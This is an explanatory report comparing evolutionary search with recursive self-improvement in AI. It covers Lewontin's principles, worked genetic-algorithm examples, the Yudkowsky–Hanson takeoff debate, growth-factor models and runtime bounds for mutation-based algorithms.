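# Evolutionary search and recursive self-improvement in AI: what mutation, recombination and the unit of selection can and cannot predict

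## How evolutionary search works and what self-modification changes

Evolutionary search finds good designs by copying existing ones with changes and keeping the copies that do better. Biological evolution works this way, and since the 1950s computer scientists have written programs that do the same with circuits, game strategies and code. In recursive self-improvement, an AI's improvements to AI systems make the next improvements easier or better. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's idea concerned feedback in technological development. It therefore covers a laboratory full of people and AI agents as well as a single program rewriting its own code.

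There are few precedents for estimating how fast recursive self-improvement could run. Evolution is an obvious one because it produced human intelligence without a designer. Some people conclude from it that improvement is slow and blind, while others hold that a system able to redesign itself is not bound by evolution's limits. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact picture of both evolution and self-modification.

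### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Members of a population differ (variation). Some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential success). Offspring resemble their parents in their rates of survival and reproduction (inheritance). As long as all three hold, the population evolves.

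Natural selection can act on things that are not alive. Lewontin's example is a set of test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants. With a substance that interferes with copying, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1; without the substance, both doubled every minute. In an hour with the substance, the resistant variant would double thirty times and the original fewer than fifteen.

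Lewontin stressed that the principles don't depend on any particular mechanism of inheritance. They don't depend on where the variation comes from either. In biology, a mutation, which is a change to a copy of a design, arises regardless of whether it helps. But the principles would still hold if an engineer picked every change. Evolution by selection therefore doesn't have to be blind, which matters for AI systems in which a language model proposes changes and a test determines which ones are kept.

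### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm is a computer program that runs this logic on strings of symbols. John Holland developed the method at the University of Michigan in the 1960s. Ingo Rechenberg's "evolution strategies", from the same decade, began with one parent and one mutated offspring; Holland used a whole population and let its members exchange parts. The loop, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, sets it out, runs as follows:

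1. Population: generate a set of random bit strings, each encoding a candidate solution.
2. Scoring: compute a score, the fitness, for each string.
3. Selection: draw pairs of parents, giving higher-scoring strings better odds. The same string can come up more than once.
4. Crossover (recombination): with some probability, cut both parents at the same random point and swap the pieces, which makes two children. Otherwise copy the parents.
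5. Mutation: flip each bit of the children with a small probability, such as 0.001.
6. Replacement: discard the old population, put the children in its place and return to scoring.

One pass is a generation, and a run typically lasts from 50 to 500 generations or more.

One generation can be worked out by hand using four strings of six bits, each scored by its number of ones. Under the most common selection rule, the expected number of times a string becomes a parent is its score divided by the population's average score, which is 2.25 in this example.

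| String | Score | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|
| A: 110100 | 3 | 1.33 |
| B: 001011 | 3 | 1.33 |
| C: 010000 | 1 | 0.44 |
| D: 100010 | 2 | 0.89 |

Suppose the four draws pair A with B and then A with D, so that C leaves no offspring. A and B cross over after the third bit. A and D do not cross, and the copy of D suffers one mutation, in its fourth bit. (At a rate of 0.001 a population this small would see a flip about once in forty generations; the example includes one for show.)

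| Child | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 110011 | First half of A, second half of B | 4 |
| 001100 | First half of B, second half of A | 2 |
| 110100 | Copy of A | 3 |
| 100110 | Copy of D with one bit flipped | 3 |

The total score has gone from 9 to 12 and the average from 2.25 to 3. Selection contributed two of the three points by giving C's place to a second copy of A, and mutation contributed the other. Crossover added nothing to the total, because it only moves ones from string to string, but it made a child better than any parent, which later generations can build on. The mutation was rather lucky. A random flip is less likely to help as the strings get better, and in the new best string, four of the six possible flips would lower the score.

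Variation can also destroy good designs. In Mitchell's worked example with eight-bit strings, average fitness rises from 3 to 3.5, but the best string disappears because crossover breaks up one copy and a mutation spoils the other. Holland, in *Genetic Algorithms*, nonetheless treated crossover as the main driver of the search and mutation as a safeguard against the population becoming uniform. He supported this view with his schema theorem, a result about which fragments of strings spread.

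The political scientist Robert Axelrod applied the method to a larger problem, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. He encoded strategies as strings of 70 letters, which allows 2^70 possibilities, and each run scored only about a thousand of them, 20 strategies over 50 generations. Mitchell recounts that most of the evolved strategies resembled "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move and had won Axelrod's tournaments of human-written programs, and that many scored substantially higher than tit for tat. But the score was the average result against eight fixed opponents, and the top strategies exploited specific weaknesses of those eight, so there is no reason to expect them to do as well against others. When Axelrod had the strategies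 play one another instead, uncooperative ones spread at first and cooperative ones took over after 10 to 20 generations, because each strategy's fitness now depended on the rest of the population.

### Landscapes, valleys and units

Biologists distinguish the genotype, the inherited description of a design, from the phenotype, the thing built from it. If a bit string encodes the wiring of a neural network, the string is the genotype and the network is the phenotype. The relation between the two determines what a random change does. With a suitable encoding, flipping one bit gives a slightly different design, whereas a random change to the text of an ordinary computer program usually breaks it. Holland saw finding a better encoding as the main problem in breeding software.

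A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genotype and places similar genotypes close together, so one can picture fitness as height. Mitchell's smallest example uses two-bit genotypes: 00 has fitness 0.7, 01 has 1.0, 10 has 0.1 and 11 has 0, so the peak is at 01.

The same four numbers illustrate epistasis, the dependence of one change's effect on which other changes are present. Turning the second bit from 0 to 1 raises the score if the first bit is 0 and lowers it if the first bit is 1. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) calls such a reversal sign epistasis. The problem of counting ones has no epistasis, so a string five changes short of the top can reach it by making those changes in any of 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and every step raises the score. With sign epistasis, some orders, and sometimes all of them, include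 a step that lowers the score.

When no path of successive improvements leads to a better design, the population faces a fitness valley, a set of worse designs that it must cross, or jump over in one step, to reach the better one. The most basic case, according to *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, involves two changes that are each harmful alone but harmless together. In a folded RNA molecule, for example, a G may pair with a C. Changing the G to a C, or the C to a G, breaks the pair, but making both changes restores it. Here the new pair is only as good as the original. If it were better, the population would gain by reaching it, but either change alone would still be harmful.

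It is hard to tell from a few interactions whether a landscape contains valleys. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof that a landscape with *n* peaks needs at least *n* − 1 cases in which two changes each reverse the other's effect. But they cite other work implying that a landscape with very many positions can have such cases almost everywhere and still have a single peak. So strong interactions among the parts of an AI system do not by themselves show that step-by-step search will get stuck.

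Selection also makes no progress on a fitness landscape that is flat except for one spike. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan in which a network has 20 connections and only one of 1,048,576 possible settings is correct. A genetic algorithm alone never found it. Hinton and Nowlan then let networks leave some connections open and guess at them up to 1,000 times in a lifetime. A network with some connections right and the rest open could now reach the answer by guessing, and sooner if fewer were open, so selection could favor partly correct designs. The population went on to evolve networks with every connection correct from the start, even though the guesses were random and no network passed on what it had learned.

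The unit of selection is the thing whose success or failure decides which designs leave copies. It can be a gene, an organism or a population. In software, it can be a program or a whole lineage, meaning a design and all its descendants. Lewontin describes a case in mice where selection acts on genes, organisms and populations at once, so whether a gene variant counts as successful depends on the level. Certain variants spread because they end up in more than their share of a male's sperm. Mice that inherit two copies die or are sterile, which limits the variants' spread, and a small population may die out if a variant that causes sterility takes over.

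### Changing a design on purpose

In this report, the "improver" is whatever produces the changes to a system. It can be a programmer, as in engineering, or mutation and recombination together with natural selection, as in biology. In deliberate self-modification, the improver is part of the system it changes. It has a model of the design, diagnoses faults, and changes several parts at once if a repair requires it.

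An improver that knows the score counts ones can change all three zeros in string A, 110100, to ones in a single step. Random mutation at a rate of 0.001 per bit makes exactly that change about once in a billion copies. The improver can also cross a valley three changes wide, provided it can predict that the score is higher on the far side.

If the improver's model of the design is wrong, a large change can be wrong in several places at once, and the improver needs a test to find out. Once it tries several versions and keeps the one that passes, it is using selection again. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the theoretical extreme that avoids this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code if it can first prove the rewrite beneficial. Practical systems have to rely on weaker evidence than proof. *What Improves,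 Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, reports that language models correcting their own answers can fail to improve them or make them worse, but that reliably identifying the error can improve the revision. Some systems therefore give the model outside evidence, such as the error messages from running its code.

Most current systems thus use what may be called directed variation. Their changes come from a source that has some information about what is wrong or what might work, but the changes are not guaranteed to help. The advantage this information gives over chance will vary from task to task, and asking how large it is seems to us more useful than asking whether a system is evolutionary.

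### Improving the product and improving the improver

A system can modify itself deliberately, and get better, without improving recursively. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, explain the difference with a robot that is learning to grasp objects. If the robot updates its grasping from failed attempts, the product has improved. If the system also notices that its training data contain too few cases of slipping, changes how it collects data and uses the new procedure from then on, the improver has changed. In symbols, lightly adapted from theirs:

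xₜ₊₁ = U(xₜ, Dₜ; φₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

Here x is the learner (the product), D is the experience available in round t, φ is the improver, U is the update the improver carries out, and R is whatever revises the improver. If φ never changes, the process is ordinary learning by a fixed method.

A standard genetic algorithm fits the first equation, with the population as x, the scores as D, and the rules and rates for selection, crossover and mutation as φ. Those rules stay the same for the whole run, so the algorithm searches the same way in generation 500 as in generation 1, however good the strings have become. The rules are a little less fixed in biology, where genes affect both mutation rates and recombination, so selection can alter them. One argument for fast self-improvement rests on the contrast between this nearly fixed process and an AI that could rewrite its entire improver.

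A changed improver may be worse than the original. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter criterion, under which each system in a series must help build the next, and each new system must either achieve a similar improvement with less effort or a larger one with the same resources. Meeting this criterion does not determine how fast progress will be. The same paper notes that even if improvements require more and more work, progress can still accelerate in calendar time if the capacity to do that work grows faster.

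One can test whether a new improver is better than the old one by starting both from the same system, giving them the same budget and comparing the results. Liu and colleagues report such a test of MetaRSI-v1, a system that updates an AI's data, model and surrounding code. In the second round, the revised improver gained 7.2 points and the unrevised one 4.9; over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. These figures leave out the resources used to revise the improver, which the experimenters counted separately. The revised improver was better, but the gains per round shrank with both.

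Real systems often mix features of evolution and deliberate design. Promptbreeder, another system in the survey by Liu and colleagues, evolves both the prompts it gives to a language model and the instructions for mutating them, so part of the process that improves the prompts also changes. AIDE² accumulates rewrites of an AI research agent, but the program that produced the rewrites stayed fixed during the main run. Evolution's slowness is evidence about an AI system only where that system shares the feature that made evolution slow.

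| Point of comparison | Evolutionary search in its classical form | Deliberate self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a change | Usually small, such as one bit or one letter of DNA, so valleys can block the way | Any size, including several interdependent parts in one step |
| Source of a change | Copying errors or random flips, without regard to their effect | Diagnosis of a fault, only as reliable as the improver's model of the design |
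| How parts combine | Crossover of two parents at random points | The improver chooses the parts and can adapt them to fit |
| What the score applies to | Finished designs, judged by a fitness function or by the copies they leave | Finished designs, single changes before adoption, or a new version's ability to produce further improvements |
| Whether the improver changes | No in a standard genetic algorithm; to a limited extent in biology | Optional, but necessary for recursive self-improvement |

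## The argument that self-improving AI would escape evolution's limits

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that a self-redesigning AI would escape evolution's limits, developing it from about 2001 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He argued that evolution works under handicaps that a designer does not share, and that an AI improving itself would create a feedback loop that neither evolution nor human culture has had. The first claim can be true without the loop producing fast growth, and much of the later dispute is about whether it would.

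### Atomic mutations and random recombinations

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early statement of evolution's handicaps, describes natural evolution as design and testing with zero intelligence: "All mutations are atomic; all recombinations are random."

In computing, an atomic operation is a single indivisible step. A mutation is atomic in the sense that selection acts on its immediate effect, not on what it could do in combination with later mutations. A mutation can still be large, since a copying error can duplicate a whole gene. But if its benefit depends on another mutation that hasn't happened yet, only luck will keep it in the population until then. Recombination is random in the sense that the points where two parents' genes are cut and joined don't depend on what the genes do. An engineer putting one car's engine into another car's body would move the whole engine,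 whereas random crossover might move half of it.

A year later, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) argued that a complex organ can evolve only along a path on which each step is an advantage when it appears, because selection cannot favor a part for its future usefulness. Its example is a simplified eye that needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If each gene is present in 20% of the population, independently of the others, the chance that an individual has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, so selection has almost no complete eyes to act on. If four of the genes are already universal, however, a mutation that supplies the fifth gives every carrier a complete eye. Complex organs therefore evolve by additions to parts that nearly every member of the species has, and those parts must have spread because they were useful for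 something else. Once other parts depend on them, most changes to them are harmful, so evolution also has to preserve most of the complexity that already exists.

Besides changing several parts at once, a human designer can add a part that a later plan will need. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI need not follow the human route. Evolution accumulated much specialized machinery before general intelligence appeared, but an AI project could start with a crude general intelligence and use it to help build the rest. Designers can also test parts separately. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* gives the example that evolution can't try ten livers in one body and keep the best, but has to try ten people.

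In 2001 he granted that millions or billions of blind mutations sometimes beat the best efforts of human programmers. In 2002 he also granted that evolution had probably put more total design effort into the simpler levels of the brain than a programming team could.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the freedom to redesign is worth so much. In *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010), he compares minds with cities. The land around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organized, yet nobody understands that organization in depth. Nobody expects a theorist to design a vastly better city in a flash of insight, because cities work mostly by getting many details right. Hanson likewise expects minds to improve gradually, because their parts depend on one another too intricately for anyone to manage a vast redesign.

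If a redesign changes ten interdependent parts and the designer gets each one right 90% of the time, all ten will be right in about 35% of attempts. With fifty parts, the figure falls to about 0.5%. Testing the parts separately, as in the liver example, would let the designer fix the bad ones before combining them. The value of foresight therefore depends heavily on whether a system can be divided into parts that can be tested separately. Ordinary software often can be, including the code that trains an AI model and the scaffold (the code, prompts and tools around the model), but the inside of a trained neural network mostly cannot.

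### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper divides an improving process into an improver and a content base, the stock of things it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant while items in the content base make further items easier to add. His examples are evolution acting on the genes of human ancestors, where some adaptations made others possible, and human brains acting on a growing stock of knowledge. In a strongly self-improving process, additions to the content base also make the improver more intelligent. He called an AI of this kind a seed AI, and he thought fully recursive improvement had no known analogue.

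In the equations given earlier, the improver φ stays fixed in a weak process, no matter how fast x grows. A weak process can still accelerate, as human knowledge did while human brains stayed essentially the same. Accelerating AI progress would therefore not by itself show that strong self-improvement had begun.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would then go. Human knowledge grew exponentially because an already powerful intelligence was working on it. A seed AI would start out weak, so he thought its growth might be slower than exponential early on and faster later. He described a stage at which the AI finds many useful changes to itself, but only the programmers' changes raise its intelligence enough to reveal new kinds of improvement. Later, the AI's own changes would sometimes do so. His "ladder question" was whether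 climbing one rung reveals enough opportunities to reach the next.

One objection to the distinction is that the strong loop already exists, since chip engineers use computers to design faster computers. In a thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky asked how much Intel's progress would slow if its engineers could use only computers from 1998, or speed up if they received sealed computers from 2018. He could not answer, but if progress barely changed, the improver would consist mainly of the engineers' brains, with the computers a minor part. A laboratory could run a version of this test on AI research by giving some of its staff last year's AI systems and comparing their progress with that of the other staff.

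### The growth factor k

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated these questions in a series of blog posts in late 2008. In one of them, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky used the multiplication factor k from nuclear physics, which makes the ladder question more exact. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The factor k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in layers, and Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. While k was below 1, the reaction rose to some level and stayed there. In the first self-sustaining run, k was 1.0006 and the intensity doubled every two minutes.

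To apply this to self-improvement, suppose that the first round of improvement adds one unit of capability and that each round enables a next round k times as large. After n rounds the total gain is

1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k), for k other than 1.

If k is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − k) and never exceeds it. If k is 1 or more, the total has no upper bound.

| Rounds completed | Total gain, k = 0.8 | Total gain, k = 1 | Total gain, k = 1.1 |
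|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 5 | 6.11 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 10 | 15.94 |
| 20 | 4.94 | 20 | 57.27 |
| No end | 5 | Unbounded | Unbounded |

With k = 0.8, the tenth round adds only 0.13 units, and the total is already close to its limit of 5. With k = 1.1, the tenth round adds 2.36 units, and later rounds add more. Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) uses a bond as an analogy. At 10% interest, $100 earns $100 in ten years if the owner spends the interest (k = 1) and $159 if they reinvest it (k = 1.1).

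The threshold is sharp in theory, but when k is close to 1, knowing which side it falls on can give a misleading idea of how much improvement to expect and how soon. With k = 0.99, the process eventually stops, but the total gain is 100 times the first improvement. The process never stops if k = 1.0006, but the size of a round takes about 1,155 rounds to double. Fermi's reactor completed that many rounds in two minutes, while an AI developer completing one round a month would need 96 years.

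The length of a round therefore matters as much as k. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls it the generation time. He shows that if it cannot fall below some minimum, growth can be faster than exponential but cannot become infinite by a fixed date, as it does in some popular models. He contrasts this with a model by Ray Solomonoff that has no such minimum, in which computers do the research that doubles their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, because there are limits to how quickly anyone can train a model or produce a new generation of chips.

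Yudkowsky expected self-improving systems to end up either well below or well above the threshold. He gave optimizing compilers, which rewrite programs to run faster, as an example of systems below it. A compiler that rewrites itself might gain 50% in speed once, and then nothing more. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb, improved some of them and then stalled. Both systems had escaped blind mutation, one of evolution's main handicaps, but k was still below 1. Above the threshold, he expected what he called "FOOM", a rise within weeks or hours to a level far above anything else. Steady growth at a pace humans find familiar would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

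This inference is weaker if k changes. Suppose k starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.05 each round as the easy improvements run out. The gains per round grow at first, then shrink, and the total reaches 8.9 after ten rounds and levels off at about 9.4. Yudkowsky replied that the evolution of human brains shows no such diminishing returns, though this depends on how one reads the record of human origins. But he acknowledged that deliberate design might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

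Recent models treat the opposing forces explicitly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that could do the whole of AI research, from choosing questions to running experiments. In a related model that Ord describes, A is the efficiency of AI software, the amount of computing hardware is fixed, and A grows at a rate proportional to

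A^(1 + λ − β).

Here λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Growth is faster than exponential if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and slower than exponential if the values are swapped. An AI that can plan ahead, cross fitness valleys and combine parts sensibly will get more out of each unit of effort than evolution did, but that does not settle whether λ is larger than β or, in the simpler model, whether k is larger than 1.

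### Many small, shared innovations

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. He expected AI to arrive gradually, as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did. Many people would improve various technologies over decades or centuries, and each new technology would lead to others, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and then the railroad.

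On this view, it is hard to see why one AI's innovations would not spread to others. A comment supporting Hanson under *Surprised by Brains* (2008) observed that early humans' genetic improvements could not spread to chimpanzees, because species rarely exchange useful genes. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and communication, which has limited how far ahead the first inventors could get. Yudkowsky answered that the important gains would come from rewriting basic cognitive algorithms, which a human brain could not adopt. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008), he added that AIs with different architectures would find it hard to exchange what they had learned.

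This dispute is mainly about where growth happens. Yudkowsky noted that most critics objected to the word "fast" in his forecast, whereas Hanson objected to "local". As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's scenario, though he warned that he might have it wrong, many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy improve together, growing exponentially with a much shorter doubling time than today's. The k model allows for this. Suppose that each improvement enables others 0.5 times as large in the same laboratory and 0.6 times as large elsewhere. No laboratory could take off alone, but the industry as a whole would have k = 1.1. Evidence that innovations spread quickly therefore counts against one AI pulling far ahead, but much less against fast progress overall.

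Hanson also questioned whether anyone should rely on the idea of recursion before it had proved useful in familiar cases. In *Test Near, Apply Far* (2008), he argued that new abstractions are easy to invent and that people should test them on subjects they already know well. Yudkowsky asked how that rule would have worked for the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule is easier to follow now because researchers can run experiments on agents that rewrite their own code.

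### Random tweaks and fast evolution

Another challenge to Yudkowsky's argument is that evolution's methods need not be slow in software. In the simplest version, an AI makes small random changes to its own code, tests them much faster than people could, and keeps the ones that work, without needing to understand itself.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky thought that blindly mutating an AI and testing it on chess might even produce a superintelligence, given something like 10²⁵ operations per second. He objected to how much computing power this would take. Suppose an AI has 1,000 units of computing power and each test uses 10. It can put 990 units into devising a single change, 90 into each of ten changes, 10 into each of fifty, or none into each of a hundred random ones. If the single change has a 50% chance of working, each of the ten needs about a 7% chance to give the same odds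 of at least one success, each of the fifty needs 1.4%, and each of the hundred needs 0.7%. Random changes to ordinary program code will seldom do that well. But if a test used only 0.1 units, the AI could test 10,000 random changes, and each would need only a 0.007% chance. Yudkowsky concluded that blind or nearly blind mutation makes sense for small components, such as a sorting routine, and for AIs too immature to do better.

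Random tweaking is recursive only if the accepted changes improve the tweaking itself, for instance by making tests run faster. It could then accelerate, if testing sped up faster than useful changes became rarer. If each accepted change speeds up testing by 10% and makes useful changes 5% rarer, the wait for the next one shrinks by about 4% each time. If testing speeds up by only 5% and useful changes become 10% rarer, the wait grows by about 6%.

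*Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that the evolution of AI code would be neither. Humans take about two decades to produce a new generation, while computers can send code across the planet in seconds, including to machines that are not their offspring. Most new code in an AI would also come from computation and learning, so it would not be random. Selection would still continue, because code that causes itself to be kept and copied becomes more common. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this combination, with AIs designing their descendants and selection depending on how well those descendants propagate.

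This argument fits Lewontin's principles, and it means the slowness of biological evolution is no reason to expect slow AI progress. It gives less reason to expect fast self-improvement, because the code that spreads best isn't necessarily the best at AI research and may spread just because it takes little compute to run or is hard to remove.

### Observations that would separate the views

In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky listed outcomes that should not happen if he was right:

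- A self-modifying AI climbs from very low ability to the level of a very smart human, and then stops.
- Programmers push an AI that does little self-modification up to the human level and somewhat beyond, and it keeps improving smoothly, with no insight into its own workings and no intelligence explosion.
- Many specialized AIs, none of them more competent overall than a person, trade knowledge and skills and take off together.

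The third item is his version of Hanson's forecast. Hanson's position also implies that innovations will soon reach competitors, leads will stay modest, and many small improvements will usually beat sweeping redesigns. If random tweaks are enough, undirected changes should produce improvements as fast as directed ones given the same total resources, including those used for thinking and testing. And if selection on AI code matters as much as the Forum essay suggests, traits that help code spread should become common even where no developer wanted them.

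Developments since 2008 fit parts of both main forecasts. General-purpose language models do many kinds of work, which counts against the forecast of an economy of narrow specialists. But several companies have models of broadly similar ability, and human researchers have driven most of the progress. The forecasts differ most about what happens once AI does most of the research, so this record is not yet a strong test of either.

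One could also try to measure k directly by recording each round's gain, resources used and duration. In the MetaRSI-v1 experiment described earlier, the gains shrank from round to round, so k was below 1 on that scale. But k depends heavily on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of winning. If a program gains 100 rating points every round, k is 1 in rating points but about 1.8 in odds, because its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 each round. An estimate of k is informative about self-improvement only if the scale reflects the ability to do AI research, since that is what the next round needs.

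## What mathematics says about mutation and crossover

Computer scientists have proved how long simple evolutionary algorithms take on a few artificial problems, and the proofs quantify the handicaps that Yudkowsky described in words. Time here means the number of trials, or designs tested, before the algorithm first tests the best one. Computation between trials isn't counted, so the measure suits cases where testing uses most of the resources.

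### Small steps on a smooth landscape

The simplest mutation-only algorithm, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, keeps a single string of n bits. In each trial it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

OneMax is the problem of counting ones from the earlier worked example. Suppose that i zeros remain. The chance that a trial flips one particular zero and nothing else is (1/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Any of the i zeros will do, so the chance of an improvement is at least i/(en) and the expected wait is at most en/i trials. Adding up the waits from i = n down to i = 1 gives

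en(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ e·n·ln n.

For n = 100, the sum is about 1,410 trials. This is somewhat too high, because a random string starts with about half its bits right and some trials fix two bits at once. A sharper formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives about 1,070. Guessing strings at random would take about 10³⁰ trials, so blind mutation with selection is far better than chance. But progress slows as the string improves, and fixing the last zero alone takes about 270 trials.

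A larger population does not reduce the expected number of trials. *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA* (2011) cites a proof by Dirk Sudholt that no mutation-based algorithm with a rate of 1/n finds a unique best string in fewer expected trials than the (1+1) algorithm needs for OneMax. The proof covers algorithms with many parents and many offspring. Running trials in parallel saves time but does not lower this minimum.

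### The price of a valley

Jump, the standard test problem for valleys, scores strings like OneMax, except that strings with between 1 and k − 1 zeros score worse than all others. (Here k is the width of the valley, not the growth factor k.) The algorithm easily reaches a string with k zeros and then has to flip all k of them in the same trial. The chance of flipping exactly those bits is (1/n)ᵏ(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so the expected wait is about e·nᵏ trials. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) proves that the algorithm can avoid this wait only in the tiny share of runs that start with an unusually good string.

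With n = 100 and k = 4, the chance of crossing the valley in a single trial is 0.01⁴ × 0.99⁹⁶, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁹, so the expected wait is about 2.6 × 10⁸ trials. Reaching the edge of the valley takes at most about a thousand trials.

| Changes needed at once (n = 100) | Expected trials | Time at 1,000 trials per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2 | 27,000 | 27 seconds |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 44 minutes |
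| 4 | 260 million | 3 days |
| 5 | 26 billion | 10 months |
| 6 | 2.6 trillion | 82 years |

Each additional change needed to cross a valley multiplies the wait by about n, the number of parts in the design. This weakens the argument that random tweaking will be fast in software because software tests are fast. For a design with 100 parts, making tests a thousand times faster lets the algorithm cross valleys only about one and a half changes wider in the same time, and the gain is smaller for designs with more parts.

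*Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) reports that algorithms which discard all parents every generation, and so can accept worse strings, also need at least order nᵏ trials on Jump. ("Order" means the formula is right up to a constant factor when n is large.) This is because a string in the valley has many more ways to go back up the hill than to continue across. However, Jump is a harsher test than many other landscapes because it has no way around the valley.

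### What a better searcher saves

If the OneMax score is the number of positions that match a hidden target, nobody can write down the answer in advance, so the problem becomes a fair test of how much faster a cleverer searcher could be. The (1+1) algorithm takes exactly as long on this version as on the original.

Ordinary mutation is unbiased, meaning it treats all positions alike and treats zeros and ones alike. According to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), any algorithm that makes each new string by unbiased mutation of one earlier string needs at least order n log n trials. An algorithm that may test any string needs only order n/log n.

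The lower limit on the free searcher's trials comes from counting information. With n = 100, a score is one of 101 numbers, so a trial gives at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. The target contains 100 unknown bits, so the searcher needs at least 15 trials. *Faster Black-Box Algorithms Through Higher Arity Operators* (2010) shows that for large n a searcher can come within a factor of about two of this limit. It only has to test random strings and then work out which target fits all the scores, as a Mastermind player would. For instance, if flipping two bits leaves the score unchanged, the searcher can infer that exactly one of them was right, whereas the (1+1) algorithm keeps no record of such facts.

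| Searcher on OneMax with a hidden target, n = 100 | Trials |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | About 10³⁰ |
| (1+1) algorithm | About 1,070 |
| Flip each bit once, in order, and note the effect | At most 101 |
| Free choice of strings, with deduction | At least 15; the formula for large n suggests about 30 |

On this problem, blind mutation needs roughly 35 to 70 times as many trials as the best possible experimenter. The factor grows slowly with the number of bits, reaching several hundred for a million bits. Such a reduction in trials would be very valuable in a laboratory where each trial is a training run, but it is far smaller than the reduction from replacing random guessing with selection.

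*Faster Black-Box Algorithms Through Higher Arity Operators* proves that even an unbiased algorithm needs only on the order of n/log n evaluations if it may combine any number of earlier strings. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) shows that an algorithm can match this when it sees only how the strings rank, not their scores. An algorithm therefore doesn't need to know beforehand which bits matter to search this fast. The (1+1) algorithm is slower because it lacks memory of past trials and a way to reason from them.

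The comparison counts only trials, so it leaves out the work that deliberate design takes to make deductions and to find out what kind of problem it is. The searcher's deductions are valid only because the score counts matches. Design has no advantage when the scores give no clues. In Hinton and Nowlan's landscape, for example, any searcher who learns only whether a setting is correct has to try about half of all the settings on average.

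On some problems, the gap is also exponential. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had language models design search algorithms and prove bounds on their running times, which the proof checker Lean verified. For one test he invented a problem in which n points form a ring in a hidden order, and the aim is to select as many as possible without selecting two neighbors. The score is the number of selected points, plus a bonus of n (for even n) if no two are neighbors. A random set of points almost always contains neighbors, and adding a point to such a set always raises its score. This pushes the (1+1) algorithm toward selecting all the points, and from there the nearest set without neighbors is n/2 changes away. Lehre proved that the algorithm's expected running time grows exponentially with n.

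Claude Fable 5.1 designed an algorithm that needs only on the order of n² trials, or roughly 10,000 for n = 100. It selects two points at a time and uses the bonus to tell whether they are neighbors. It follows the ring from neighbor to neighbor, coloring the points alternately, and then selects all points of one color.

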